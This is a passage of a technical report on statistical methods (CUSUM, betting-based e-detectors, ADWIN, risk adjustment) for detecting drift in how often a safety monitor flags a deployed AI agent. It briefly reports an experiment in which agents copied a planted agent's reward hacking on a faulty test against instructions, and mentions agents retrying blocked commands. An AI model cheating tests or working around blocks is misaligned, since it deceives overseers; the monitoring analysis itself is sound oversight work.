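| Triggers a day | Evidence per day (*D*) | Law, one false alarm a year | Law, one in ten years | CUSUM, one a year | CUSUM, one in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 to 30 | 2.16 | 3 days | 4 days | 3 days | 4 days |
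| 20 to 25 | 0.58 | 10 days | 14 days | 7 days | 11 days |
| 20 to 22 | 0.097 | 61 days | 85 days | 28 days | 50 days |
| 2 to 2.5 | 0.058 | 102 days | 142 days | 38 days | 75 days |

The law overstates the delay for small changes because it becomes exact only as false alarms become very rare. With a threshold of ln 365, a chart tuned to a rise from 20 to 22 would average about 18 years between false alarms, so its operator can lower the threshold considerably and still average only one false alarm a year. *Quickest Change Detection with Non-Stationary Post-Change Observations* (Liang, Tartakovsky and Veeravalli, 2021) gives a more precise version of the law, which subtracts a constant from ln γ that is larger for smaller changes.

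The threshold affects the delay much less than the size of the change and the volume of triggers do. Making false alarms ten times rarer adds about four days to the detection of a jump from 20 to 25 triggers a day. Shrinking the jump to two, from 20 to 22, multiplies the delay by six under the law and by nearly four for the tuned chart. For small changes, the daily evidence *D* is roughly half the baseline count times the square of the proportional rise. Halving the proportional rise therefore cuts *D* to a quarter, and running ten times as many sessions multiplies it by ten. Under the law, a 25% rise from 200 triggers a day takes about one day to detect.

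Only additional sessions add evidence of drift. The review *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021) shows a CUSUM chart detecting a small shift after 60 observations, which would take two months with daily data or one second with 60 observations a second. An operator who splits a day's 20 triggers into 24 hourly counts may get an alarm a few hours earlier, but has no more evidence per day because the triggers are the same.

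A more accurate monitor can shorten the detection delay more than a better chart can. In the running example, about 12 of the 20 daily triggers are false. If the monitor raised no false triggers, the same change in behaviour would raise the daily count from 8 to about 13, and the delay predicted by the law would fall from ten days to about four.

Itkin also shows how a poorly tuned chart lengthens the delay. Any CUSUM chart has its own effective rate of evidence, which cannot exceed *D* and equals it only when the chart adds up the true log-likelihood ratio. If triggers rise from 20 to 23 on a chart tuned to 25, the effective rate is 0.13 a day instead of the best possible 0.21, so the law gives a delay of 45 days instead of 27. A chart can estimate the size of the change from recent data instead of assuming it. For one such design, *Quickest Change Detection for Multiple Data Streams Using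 the James-Stein Estimator* (2024) gives an upper bound on the delay equal to the law's value plus a term that grows like the square root of ln γ. As false alarms become rarer, the extra delay from not knowing the size therefore shrinks to nothing relative to the law's value, though only slowly.

### When the change is gradual

In a gradual change the daily evidence starts near zero and grows. Liang and colleagues extended the delay law to this case. If *D*ᵢ is the evidence from day *i* of the change, the smallest achievable delay is approximately the number of days *n* at which the running total reaches ln γ:

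$$D_1+D_2+\dots+D_n=\ln\gamma.$$

Suppose the average rises by β triggers every day. The daily evidence then grows roughly with the square of the time since the drift began, and the total with its cube, which gives

$$n\approx\left(\frac{6\,\mu_0\ln\gamma}{\beta^{2}}\right)^{1/3}.$$

If the average climbs from 20 to 25 over 90 days and one false alarm a year is allowed, detection takes about 62 days, by which time the average has reached 23.4. The first 30 days supply only 0.7 of the 5.9 units of evidence required, so they are not very informative whichever chart is used. Allowing only one false alarm in ten years lengthens the delay by just a week.

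This version of the law also overstates the delay. For a rise of 0.01 standard deviations a day it gives 72 days, while the best EWMA chart in Aerne, Champ and Rigdon's comparison took 54. But in their results, a drift ten times slower took about four times as long to detect, which is close to the cube-root law's factor of 4.6.

A long delay does less damage when the drift is slow. In the example, a sudden jump that goes unnoticed for ten days leads to about 65 extra breaches. The 90-day climb goes unnoticed for about six times as long, until the alarm on day 62, but leads to only about twice as many extra breaches, roughly 135.

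To come close to this limit, a chart must compare the counts with a rising average, and the simple CUSUM recursion no longer works. Liang and colleagues give an example with three observations. The second puts the most likely start of the change on day 2, but a large third observation moves it back to day 1. A chart that had reset on day 2 would have discarded the evidence from day 1. Their procedure instead keeps a window of recent observations and tries every starting day within it. The window must be longer than the expected delay, so for the 90-day climb it must cover more than two months. If the speed of the drift is unknown, the procedure also tries a range of speeds and is still asymptotically optimal.

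The theorem applies only if evidence keeps accumulating fast enough. It does not apply if an agent's behaviour recovers so quickly that the daily evidence shrinks in proportion to 1/*n*, and a chart may then never detect the episode.

Gradual change also took longer to detect than sudden change in simulations from another field. The radio-interference detector in *Drift-Resilient Predictive Interference Management* (2026) found an abrupt step within a few hundred samples but took about ten times as long to find a gradual ramp.

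### Triggers that arrive together

All the delay calculations so far assume that sessions raise triggers independently. This assumption can fail when one user submits the same awkward request all afternoon, a task runs in hundreds of near-identical copies, or an agent retries a blocked command until it gives up.

Agents can also copy one another. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) built 12 networks of 256 agents and gave them a programming problem with a faulty test. Each agent could see its neighbours' code. One planted agent in each network cheated to pass the test, although the instructions forbade cheating. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11% in the next round to 30% three rounds later. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

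Nothing about the models had changed, and when the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. A trigger chart would have climbed steeply and then returned to zero. The breaches were real, but they did not reflect a lasting change in behaviour. The result may not carry over to every deployment because it depends on the model. In Vaid's other experiments, Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a cheat.

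Even a little clustering can make false alarms much more frequent. Suppose an agent causes an average of 16 separate incidents a day. Fifteen raise one trigger each, and one, a retry loop, raises five. The average is still 20 triggers a day, but the variance is 15 × 1² + 1 × 5² = 40, twice the Poisson value. The standard deviation is then 6.3 instead of 4.5, so a limit set three Poisson standard deviations above the baseline is only 2.1 actual standard deviations above it. If the counts follow a negative binomial distribution, a common model for overdispersed counts, the probability of 34 or more triggers in a day rises from 0.27% to 2.7%. False alarms then occur about every five weeks instead of once a year. For the CUSUM chart with a threshold of 18, the interval shrinks to about seven weeks.

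*Control Charts for Poisson Counts based on the Stein-Chen Identity* (Weiß, 2023) simulates an EWMA chart set to average 370 observations between false alarms on Poisson counts. When the counts had a mean of 5 but a variance five thirds as large as the mean, false alarms came every 93 observations on average. When the mean rose to 5.25, the chart took an average of 71 observations to raise an alarm, so an alarm from this chart would be weak evidence that anything had changed.

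Milder overdispersion causes smaller errors in the predicted false-alert rate. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) used census records of 30,162 people to count correlated attributes that could cause a false alert. The variance of the counts was 1.22 times the mean, and at most thresholds the false-alert rate was within a factor of 1.6 of the Poisson prediction.

Counts can also be autocorrelated, meaning correlated from one day to the next, for example when a faulty script stays in use all week. Autocorrelation is particularly harmful to charts that accumulate evidence, because a run of high counts may have a single cause. If the correlation between successive days is ρ and fades geometrically, the variance of a total over many days is (1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ) times what it would be for independent days, or three times as large at ρ = 0.5. *Statistical process control of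 mortality series* reports that medical researchers have given the problem surprisingly little attention, and describes monthly deaths in Australian and New Zealand intensive care as correlated over lags of up to 24 months.

*Stein EWMA Control Charts for Count Processes* (Weiß, 2024) uses a second set of simulations to calculate how far the limits must widen to keep about 370 observations between false alarms. The table shows the results for a mean of 5 and the time taken to detect a rise to 5.25.

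| Type of count | Distance of each limit from the mean | Observations until alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Independent, Poisson | 1.39 | 185 |
| Independent, variance 5/3 of the mean | 1.81 | 205 |
| Poisson, correlation of 0.5 | 2.12 | 236 |
| Both overdispersed and correlated | 2.78 | 243 |

Correct limits therefore restore the false-alarm rate but slow detection. In the table, the added delay is modest, partly because a 5% rise is hard to detect even in ideal conditions.

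### Repairing the threshold

One remedy is to replace the Poisson model with the negative binomial. *Applying cusum-based methods for the detection of outbreaks of Ross River virus* gives the calculation for a CUSUM chart. The baseline mean μ₀ and variance σ² determine a parameter *r* = μ₀²/(σ² − μ₀), and the score for a day with *x* triggers becomes

$$Z=x\,\ln\frac{\mu_1(\mu_0+r)}{\mu_0(\mu_1+r)}-r\,\ln\frac{\mu_1+r}{\mu_0+r}.$$

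With a mean of 20 and a variance of 40, *r* is 20. The allowance barely changes, from 22.41 to 22.36 triggers, but each trigger above it now adds 0.105 to the evidence instead of 0.223. Keeping false alarms to one a year requires raising the threshold from about 18 triggers to about 36. The mean delay in detecting a jump in the mean to 25 then grows from seven or eight days to about 13.

Counting incidents instead of triggers works better if the clusters are easy to recognise. In the example, an operator who counts each retry loop once has 16 independent incidents a day. A tuned CUSUM chart detects a 25% rise, to 20 a day, in about nine days. The incident count would miss an agent that starts retrying more persistently, so the operator also needs to track the average number of triggers per incident. Weiß also designed charts that respond to clustering. When the variance rose to five thirds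 of the mean and the mean stayed at 5, the best of them alarmed after 32 observations on average, compared with 93 for the ordinary chart. Such a chart might reveal agents copying one another before the total has risen much.

The negative binomial model accounts for clusters within a day but not correlation between days. To handle that correlation, an operator can set the threshold by block resampling. The operator cuts the past record into blocks of, for example, 14 consecutive days, draws blocks at random with replacement, and joins them into thousands of artificial years in which nothing changes. The operator then runs the chart on these years and raises the threshold until false alarms are as rare as required. Each block preserves the clusters and weekly pattern of the original record, which shuffling single days would destroy. But a 90-day record contains only six separate blocks. An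 operator cannot learn from resampling how often bursts occur if the record contains none, and any drift already in the record becomes part of the baseline.

Simulation also lets the operator set limits from the probability of a false alarm in a given period, which is more informative than the average run length. The time to a false alarm is roughly exponential, so a chart that averages one false alarm a year has a 63% chance of at least one in a year and a 26% chance of two or more. *Statistical process monitoring to improve quality assurance of inpatient care* sets CUSUM limits for hospitals from the probability of a false alarm, using simulations adapted to each hospital's volume and mix of patients. For an agent, a 10% chance of a false alarm in a year corresponds to an average run length of about nine and a half years.

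### Baselines from short records

If the true baseline is 20 triggers a day, an estimate from thirty days of Poisson counts has a standard error of 0.8. An estimate of 19.2 makes the chart's allowance too low, and false alarms come about every four months instead of once a year. About one chart in six would start with an estimate at least that low. With an estimate of 20.8, false alarms come only every three and a half years, but the delay in detecting a jump to 25 grows from seven or eight days to about ten.

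Very short baselines are worse, especially for estimating the variance. The Ross River study estimated the mean for its negative binomial chart from seven days of data, to allow comparison with other methods. If the true variance is twice the mean, a variance estimated from seven days will fall below the mean about one time in five. The estimate then shows no overdispersion, and the formula for *r* gives a negative number.

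More baseline data would make the estimate more accurate, but the agent, its tools or its workload may change before enough can be collected. Gandy and Kvaløy (2011), in *Guaranteed Conditional Performance of Control Charts via Bootstrap Methods*, adjust the threshold instead. They resample the baseline data to find out how far the estimate could be wrong, then set the threshold so that the chart meets its false-alarm target with a chosen probability, such as 90%. This protects against an unrepresentative baseline, but the chart takes longer to detect drift.

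Another approach treats a range of averages as normal. *Asymptotically optimal sequential change detection for bounded means* (2026) proves that the evidence in the delay law is then the divergence of the new distribution from the closest one in the normal range. If every Poisson average up to 21 counts as unchanged, a jump to 25 provides 0.36 of evidence a day instead of 0.58, and the delay predicted by the law rises from 10 days to 16. Counts that arrive after monitoring begins can also help. According to *TWIN* (2025), the size of the training sample limits how well many common procedures detect small changes. Its method compares the earliest data with the most recent in windows of about equal size.

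### Many agents and many charts

A false-alarm rate that is manageable for one agent can overwhelm the people reviewing a fleet. If a company runs 200 agents and each agent's chart gives one false alarm a year, reviewers will get one about every two days. To bring the whole fleet down to one a year, each chart needs an average run length of 200 years. Because delay grows with the logarithm of the average run length, it increases much less than the run length does. For an agent whose triggers jump from 20 to 25 a day, the law's delay rises from 10 days to 19. Weiß describes a similar approach for several charts on one stream, setting their limits from the expected time until any of them alarms.

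Pooling the agents' counts into a single chart avoids multiplying false alarms and works very well if all the agents change together, for instance after an update to their shared model. With 4,000 triggers a day across the fleet, the law gives a delay of 30 days for a rise of only 1%. But if one agent jumps from 20 triggers a day to 25 and the other 199 stay the same, the total rises only to 4,005, and the law gives a delay of about five years. When a drift affects a handful of agents, pooling dilutes the change, and separate charts don't combine the evidence across those agents. *Higher-criticism for sparse multi-stream change-point detection* (2024) addresses this case by combining the separate CUSUM charts. It converts each chart's value into a p-value, the probability that an unchanged stream would produce a value at least as high, and tests whether there are more small p-values than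 chance would explain.

That test can show that something in the fleet has changed. To decide which agents to review, an operator can control the false discovery rate, the expected share of flagged agents that have not changed. The usual method, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest that is no greater than its rank times *q*/*N*, where *N* is the number of agents and *q* is the tolerated share. It flags that agent and every agent with a smaller p-value. With 200 agents and a tolerated share of 10%, an agent flagged alone needs a p-value of 0.0005 or less, but ten agents can be flagged together if all their p-values are at most 0.005.

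The procedure has two weaknesses for daily monitoring. First, its guarantee applies only to a single day. When no agent has changed, every flag is false, so a tolerated share of 10% allows false flags on up to one day in ten, or about 36 days a year. The operator therefore still needs a limit on false alarms over time. Second, the agents' p-values may move together. An altered monitor can raise all 200 charts at once, and the operator would be slow to find the common cause by reviewing the flagged agents one by one.

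### Letting costs set the threshold

"One false alarm a year" is a convention, and the delay law makes it possible to replace it with a calculation. Let *A* be the cost of investigating a false alarm, *H* the extra harm per day while a drift goes undetected, and *p* the probability that a drift starts on any given day. The average daily cost is then approximately

$$\frac{A}{\gamma}+pH\,\frac{\ln\gamma}{D},\qquad\text{which is smallest at}\qquad \gamma=\frac{A\,D}{p\,H}.$$

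Suppose an investigation costs 2,000 dollars, drifts start about once a year, and each drift is a jump from 20 to 25 triggers that causes six extra breaches a day at 50 dollars each. The best average run length is then about 1,400 days, with a detection delay of about 12 days. If each breach costs 500 dollars instead, the best average run length falls to about 140 days and the delay to between eight and nine days. The higher breach cost justifies about ten times as many false alarms, which shorten the delay by only about four days.

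The inputs are rough guesses, above all the probability of a drift, but the delay depends only on the logarithm of γ, so an error of a factor of two in any of the costs changes it by little more than a day. A more serious omission is that reviewers may check each alarm less carefully as false alarms become more frequent. A low threshold can then lengthen the time until someone recognises the drift, which is the delay that matters. When the harm is high enough that even ten days is too long, the money is better spent on a more accurate monitor or on human review of more sessions, since both increase the evidence collected each day.

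## Change-point methods that assume less

To set up a CUSUM chart, an operator has to supply the baseline, the size of the rise to look for and the distribution of the daily counts. The operator of a newly deployed agent may know none of them. Several methods work without one or more of these inputs, but they usually detect a change more slowly.

### Searching for the size of the change

The generalised likelihood ratio (GLR) removes the need to guess the size of the rise. A CUSUM chart already searches over possible starting days. The GLR also searches over possible new averages, and for each starting day the best-fitting one is simply the average count since that day. For Poisson counts the statistic is

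$$G_n=\max_{j\le n}\;m_j\left[\bar x_j\ln\frac{\bar x_j}{\mu_0}-(\bar x_j-\mu_0)\right],$$

where *m*ⱼ is the number of days from day *j* to today and *x̄*ⱼ is the average count over those days. A chart for rises ignores starting days whose average is below the baseline μ₀.

For the nine counts charted earlier, the GLR score is highest when the change is assumed to start on day 3. Days 3 to 9 average 26.7 triggers and give a score of 7.1, compared with 6.7 for the CUSUM chart tuned to 25. But the GLR score is never lower than the CUSUM score, even when nothing has changed, so it needs a higher threshold to keep false alarms equally rare.

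Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, measured the resulting delay. They simulated yes-or-no outcomes whose rate rose from 50% to 60%, and set each method to average 500 observations between false alarms. The worst average delay was 91 observations for a CUSUM chart that used the true new rate and 124 for the GLR, about a third longer. They also consider a direct online version of the GLR infeasible, because each new observation adds another starting point to check. That matters for a long stream of individual sessions, but three years of daily counts produce only about 1,100 starting days, which a computer can check almost instantly.

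The GLR works better on slow drift than one might expect from a method that assumes a sudden jump. When behaviour drifts at a steady rate, the best-fitting jump covers roughly the last two-thirds of the drift. On average, this fit gives eight-ninths of the evidence available to a chart designed for that exact drift. Because evidence grows with the cube of time, the loss lengthens the detection delay by only about 4%, not counting the effect of the GLR's higher threshold.

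Still, an operator can misjudge the size of the change more safely than any other input. If the average jumps to 22, a CUSUM chart tuned to detect a jump to 25, with one false alarm a year, takes a little over a month to raise an alarm. By the same approximation, a chart tuned to 22 is only a few days faster.

### Comparing old data with new

ADWIN, short for adaptive windowing, needs no baseline, expected size of change or assumed distribution. It assumes only that observations are independent and lie between known limits. Bifet and Gavaldà (2007) designed it in *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing* so that users would not have to guess how quickly their data change. The method keeps a window of recent observations, which grows until it detects a change. It tries splitting the window at many points into an older part and a newer part. If the averages of the two parts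 differ too much, it reports a change and drops the older part.

For values between 0 and 1, the rule reports a change when

$$|\hat\mu_0-\hat\mu_1|\ge\sqrt{\frac{1}{2m}\ln\frac{4n}{\delta}},\qquad \frac1m=\frac1{n_0}+\frac1{n_1}.$$

Here *n*₀ and *n*₁ are the sizes of the two parts, *n* is their sum, and δ limits the probability of a false split at each step.

If the window holds 90 days of sessions (180,000) at a trigger rate of 1%, and δ is 0.002, a common default, the two averages must differ by more than 0.7 percentage points for the rule to report a change, however long the new period lasts. It would therefore almost certainly never report a rise to 1.25%. The rule is this strict because it allows for the noisiest possible data, with a variance of 0.25, while these triggers have a variance of about 0.01. Common software instead uses the variance found in the window and a normal approximation.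 By a rough calculation, that version reports the rise after about three weeks, compared with seven or eight days for the tuned CUSUM chart.

The guarantee is also less useful than an average run length. At 2,000 sessions a day, a limit of 0.002 per session allows four false splits a day, although the real number is far lower. Once ADWIN has dropped the older data, the drifted rate becomes part of the new baseline.

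### A probability for every starting day

Bayesian online change-point detection gives a probability that a change has occurred. Adams and MacKay (2007), in *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection*, track the run length, which is the number of observations since the last change. They keep a probability for every possible run length and update all of them with each new count. If *H* is the prior probability of a change at each step (the hazard) and *p*(*x* | *r*) is the probability of today's count given a run of length *r*, the update is

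$$P_t(r+1)\propto P_{t-1}(r)\,p(x_t\mid r)\,(1-H),\qquad P_t(0)\propto\sum_r P_{t-1}(r)\,p(x_t\mid r)\,H.$$

The run either continues and grows by one, or a change ends it and the length returns to zero. The method estimates the average within each run from the data, so the operator does not need to supply a baseline or the size of the change. The operator does choose a family of distributions, a prior for the averages and a hazard. Adams and MacKay applied a Poisson model of this kind to a century of coal-mining explosions, with a prior average of 1,000 weeks between changes.

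The choice of hazard can determine whether there is an alarm. Suppose the nine counts follow a long record that averages 20, and the prior for a new average has a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of 10. The probability that the average changed during those nine days is then 53% if the operator expects one change a year, and 82% if the operator expects one every 90 days.

These probabilities do not guarantee any particular false-alarm rate. The model also assumes that changes are sudden and the average stays constant between them, so it represents slow drift as a series of steps. An agent that worsens in several small steps may appear to have a short run length and a well-estimated current average. The operator then has to compare that average with the original one to see how far the agent has moved.

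Computation grows with the length of the record. Adams and MacKay reduce it by discarding run lengths with negligible probability, which keeps the average computation per update roughly constant.

### Betting against "nothing has changed"

Betting methods can guarantee a false-alarm rate without knowing the full distribution of the counts. A bettor starts with one dollar and stakes the running total every day against the claim that triggers still average 20. Each day's count multiplies the bettor's wealth by a factor whose expected value is at most 1 if the claim is true, so large winnings are evidence against the claim. Statisticians call this running wealth an e-process.

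For the running example, one suitable factor is the likelihood ratio behind the CUSUM chart:

$$L=\exp(x\ln 1.25-5).$$

A day with 20 triggers multiplies the wealth by 0.58, a day with 25 by 1.78 and a day with 30 by 5.44. For Poisson counts with an average of 20, the expected value of 1.25ˣ is *e*⁵, so the expected factor is exactly 1. If the average is lower, the expected factor is below 1 and the guarantee still holds.

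By Ville's inequality, which also underlies the CUSUM chart's guarantee, the probability that the wealth ever reaches 1/α is at most α. An operator who raises an alarm when the wealth reaches 100 dollars therefore has at most a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm, however often they look. Xie recommends this kind of inference for deployed language models because people query them repeatedly and use the results selectively.

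Repeating an ordinary test gives no such protection. Oda (2026), in *What Changed?*, simulated borderline changes and recalculated a standard confidence interval after each block of data. This led to a firm verdict in 63% of runs, split almost evenly between the two possible answers. A betting version avoided this problem but was slower. Oda reports that its delay was 20% longer overall, and 1.8 to 2.6 times as long in a separate test on clear changes.

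### Restarting the bet every day

A single bet is a poor detector of late changes. While triggers average 20 a day, the wealth typically shrinks by about 42% a day, so after 90 days without a change, the starting dollar is worth about 10⁻²¹ dollars. If the average then rose to 25, the wealth would take about 12 weeks just to return to one dollar.

Shin and colleagues solve this by staking a new dollar every day and letting all the earlier bets continue. The total wealth *M* follows a simple recursion:

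$$M_n=L_n\,(M_{n-1}+1),\qquad M_0=0.$$

They call a process of this kind an e-detector. Suppose an alarm goes off on day *N*, when *M* first reaches 1/α. By then the bettor has staked *N* dollars. The bets are not profitable on average if nothing has changed, so the expected total wealth at the alarm is at most the expected number of dollars staked:

$$\frac1\alpha\le E[M_N]\le E[N].$$

The average run length is therefore at least 1/α. A threshold of 365 dollars guarantees at least a year.

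On the nine counts, total wealth passes the 365-dollar threshold on day 8, when it reaches 558 dollars. The CUSUM chart tracks only the most successful bet, which is worth 191 dollars on day 8 and passes 365 on day 9. With the same threshold, the total never triggers an alarm later than the most successful bet does. Using the total is called the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure. By a standard approximation, it averages nearly two years between false alarms, compared with about 6.3 years for the CUSUM chart.

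### Betting without a distribution

The factor above still depends on the Poisson model. If triggers cluster so that their variance is twice the mean, as in the earlier negative binomial example, the factor's expected value is 2.1 and the wealth grows even though nothing has changed. A safer factor uses only the mean. Adapting one that Shin and colleagues give for bounded data, the bettor can use

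$$L=1+0.9\left(\frac{x}{20}-1\right).$$

The factor by which each day's count multiplies the wealth has an expected value of at most 1 whenever the expected count, given the earlier days, is at most 20. This holds for any distribution of counts, even if triggers cluster within a day. But a day with 25 triggers now multiplies the wealth by only 1.23. If the counts are Poisson and their mean jumps to 25, the logarithm of the wealth grows by an average of 0.19 a day instead of 0.58, so the delay law gives a delay of 32 days instead of ten.

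Betting on each session separately would recover most of the speed, but it would require each session's chance of a trigger, given everything before it, to be at most 1%. A run of related sessions can easily break that condition. Correlation between days is also a problem for the daily bet, because a high count today may raise tomorrow's expected count above 20. The operator can raise the limit, say to 22, but the method then won't detect drift that stays below it.

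The normal rate may vary freely as long as it stays below the limit. Shin and colleagues illustrated this with eight seasons of results from the Cleveland Cavaliers, a basketball team whose chances of winning varied with form and injuries. They assumed only that the team's probability of winning was at most 49% before any improvement, and set the average run length to at least 1,000 games, or about 12 seasons. The detector raised an alarm during the 2014–15 season, after star player LeBron James returned.

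If the size of the change is unknown, the bettor can divide each dollar among several bets, for instance on averages of 22, 25 and 30. The average of several e-detectors is also an e-detector, so the guarantee still holds. It would generally fail if the bettor instead chose whichever bet had done best, as the GLR does. Dividing the dollar among three bets reduces the evidence by at most ln 3, or about 1.1, which delays detection of a jump to 25 by about two days. *Sequential change-point detection* (2022), a review of these methods, explains that the number of bets needed depends on the threshold and on the gap between the normal and changed conditions.

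As Oda points out, the guarantee applies only until the detector restarts after an alarm. To limit false alarms over a system's whole lifetime, the operator has to make the threshold stricter after each restart.

### Betting on text and images

*Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, October 2026) extended these methods to streams of text and images, without requiring anyone to specify in advance what might change. Before each new observation, the method uses past data to estimate when a change might have occurred and trains a classifier to tell the data before that point from the data after it. The bet's payoff depends on how much higher the new observation scores on the classifier than the average of 30 normal examples. Because 30 examples give only an estimate of the average normal score, the false-alarm guarantee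 is exact only in the limit of a large set of examples.

The team tested three kinds of data:

- In restaurant reviews, they raised the share that mentioned ambiance from 52% to 88%.
- In bird photographs, they raised the share showing a yellow bill from 17% to 64%, and in a separate test the share showing a white crown from 30% to 95%.
- In rheumatology notes drafted by an AI scribe, they compared clinicians' edits from the 60 days before and after a known model update.

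The experiments compared adaptive bettors with fixed monitors that scored each observation in one preset way. Some monitors measured distance from typical data, and others measured similarity to a written description of either the true change or an unrelated one. An oracle that knew the true direction of the change provided a benchmark.

Adaptive betting generally detected changes faster than the practical fixed monitors at the same nominal false-alarm rate. On the reviews, the method that used a language model to propose yes-or-no questions was second only to the oracle, and only slightly slower. On the scribe notes, bets based on numerical representations of the text were faster, because the update had changed the notes in many ways at once. The paper plots the delays but does not tabulate them, so its clearest result is the ranking of the methods.

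In each setting that used review or bird data, false alarms stayed close to or below the intended rate across 100 unchanged streams. The team did not run this check on the language-model version, but argues that it has the same guarantee. In separate simulations, 30 normal examples were enough, but with ten, false alarms came too often when the target was 10,000 observations between them.

This approach could detect a kind of breach the monitor has no rule for, because it analyses the agent's output instead of counting triggers. It would also respond to changes in the work the agent receives. All the changes in the experiments were sudden, and the first 30 to 75 observations had to be free of change, so the results do not show how well it detects slow drift.

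### Benchmarks of gradual drift

Most benchmarks run these detectors on a classifier's errors, which, like triggers, form a stream of yes-or-no outcomes. *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?* (Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle, 2026) tested ten detectors on 16 datasets and found gradual drift generally harder to detect than sudden drift. The table gives its results for one gradual stream, using errors from three classifiers.

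| Classifier | Detector | Mean delay | Observations between false alarms | Changes missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | ADWIN | 518 | 9,728 | 40% |
| Naive Bayes | CUSUM | 2,858 | 91,195 | 60% |
| Hoeffding tree | ADWIN | 603 | 6,846 | 20% |
| Hoeffding tree | CUSUM | 975 | 70,801 | 40% |
| Adaptive Hoeffding tree | ADWIN | 405 | 4,365 | 30% |
| Adaptive Hoeffding tree | CUSUM | 841 | 28,891 | 30% |

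ADWIN was faster in every case but gave about seven to ten times as many false alarms. The detectors ran at their default settings, so the results do not show which would be faster at equal false-alarm rates.

Oda adjusted the detectors to give no false alarms on unchanged streams and tested them on sudden changes. ADWIN missed 60% of the changes in one type of stream. The Page–Hinkley test, a relative of CUSUM, missed all of them at the only setting that avoided false alarms. Each type of stream had only ten runs, and the classifier kept learning, which may have reduced its errors before the evidence could build up. A frozen baseline of trigger counts would not adapt in this way.

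False-alarm results also differ between benchmarks. In *A comprehensive analysis of concept drift locality in data streams* (2023), ADWIN and a detector called DDM gave some of the fewest false alarms on unchanged streams. But Iovine and colleagues found ADWIN relatively prone to false alarms, and in Oda's tests DDM gave false alarms on most unchanged streams. A detector's ranking on one benchmark is therefore a weak guide to how it will behave on an agent's triggers.

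### Choosing between the methods

The next table compares the methods as an operator might apply them to a trigger stream. Its assessments of how well each method detects slow drift are based on the calculations above and the limited benchmark evidence.

| Method | What it assumes | Computation per update | False-alarm guarantee | Slow drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUSUM | Known baseline, size of change and distribution | Constant | Minimum average run length | Good with a low allowance |
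| GLR | Known baseline and distribution | Grows with the record, unless limited to a window | Usually set by simulation | Good, since it fits the size reached so far |
| ADWIN | Independent values within known limits | Grows with the logarithm of the window | Limit on false splits at each step | Weak for small rises |
| Bayesian online detection | Family of distributions, priors and sudden changes | Roughly constant if it drops unlikely run lengths | None | Represents drift as steps |
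| E-detector using only the mean | Upper limit on the normal mean, given the past | Constant for each bet | Minimum average run length | Possible, but slow |
| Adaptive betting | Independent observations and a set of normal examples | Refits a classifier, sometimes with language-model calls | Exact only for a large set of examples | Untested |

By Moustakides's theorem, no method in the table can have a shorter worst-case delay than a correctly set CUSUM chart with the same average run length when independent Poisson counts jump suddenly by a known amount. When triggers cluster, the negative binomial version of the chart detects a jump to 25 in about 13 days, while the delay law gives more than a month for the bet that uses only the mean. That bet is therefore most useful when an operator can justify an upper limit on the normal average but has too little data to model how the counts vary.

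## Changing workloads: evidence from medicine, public health and agent use

Suppose the agent in the running example does two types of task. Routine tasks raise a trigger in 0.5% of sessions and riskier tasks in 3%. If 80% of the 2,000 daily sessions are routine, the agent averages 20 triggers a day. If the routine share falls to 70%, the average rises to 25, although the agent handles each type exactly as before. A CUSUM chart tuned to a rise from 20 to 25 will alarm after seven or eight days on average, just as it would if the agent's behaviour had worsened.

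A change in the mix can also hide drift. If riskier tasks fall from 20% of sessions to 10%, an unchanged agent should average 15 triggers a day. An agent that has become a third more likely to raise a trigger on both types of task will still average 20, so the chart will show no change.

Hospitals have the same problem, because a surgeon who operates on sicker patients will see more of them die. They use risk adjustment, which compares the number of deaths with the number expected for those patients.

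### Scoring each day against its own tasks

An agent's expected count *E* is the number of sessions of each type multiplied by that type's baseline trigger rate, summed over the types. With 1,600 routine and 400 riskier sessions, *E* is 8 + 12 = 20, and with 1,400 and 600 it is 7 + 18 = 25. This calculation lets the workload vary in the trigger-rate identity while everything else stays at its baseline value.

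The chart then asks whether triggers are running at the expected count or 25% above it. For Poisson counts, the log-likelihood ratio for a day with *x* triggers is

$$Z=x\ln 1.25-0.25\,E.$$

When *E* is 20 this is the ordinary CUSUM score. The table compares the average daily scores with and without adjustment.

| What happens | Average triggers | Expected from tasks | Unadjusted score | Adjusted score |
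|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 20 | 20 | −0.54 | −0.54 |
| More risky tasks, same behaviour | 25 | 25 | +0.58 | −0.67 |
| Same tasks, behaviour 25% worse | 25 | 20 | +0.58 | +0.58 |
| Fewer risky tasks, behaviour a third worse | 20 | 15 | −0.54 | +0.71 |

The adjusted score is positive, and so leads to an alarm, only in the two rows where behaviour has changed.

The formula assumes that drift raises the trigger rate by the same proportion on every type of task. If all five extra triggers come from riskier tasks, the count for those tasks rises from 12 to 17. A separate chart tuned to that rise would gain 0.92 of evidence a day instead of 0.58. An operator who expects drift in a few types of task can detect it sooner by charting them separately, but will get more false alarms overall.

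### Surgeons with different patients

The standard chart of this kind comes from Steiner, Cook and colleagues (2000), in *Monitoring surgical performance using risk-adjusted cumulative sum charts*. They used records of 6,994 heart operations at one British centre between 1992 and 1998. Of these patients, 461 (6.6%) died within 30 days of surgery. They used the first two years of data to estimate how the risk of death depended on the Parsonnet score, which combines age, kidney function, diabetes and other facts known before the operation. The estimated risk ranged from 2.5% for the lowest score to 86% for the highest.

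Their chart looks for a doubling of the odds of death. For a patient with an estimated risk of *p*, the score is

$$W=\begin{cases}\ln\dfrac{2}{1+p} & \text{if the patient dies,}\\[4pt] \ln\dfrac{1}{1+p} & \text{if the patient survives.}\end{cases}$$

The death of a patient with a 2.5% risk adds 0.67 to the sum, while the death of one with a risk just over 50% adds only 0.26. Survival subtracts 0.024 for the low-risk patient and 0.43 for the high-risk one. In the running example, triggers are rare on both types of task, so every trigger adds almost the same amount and only the expected total matters.

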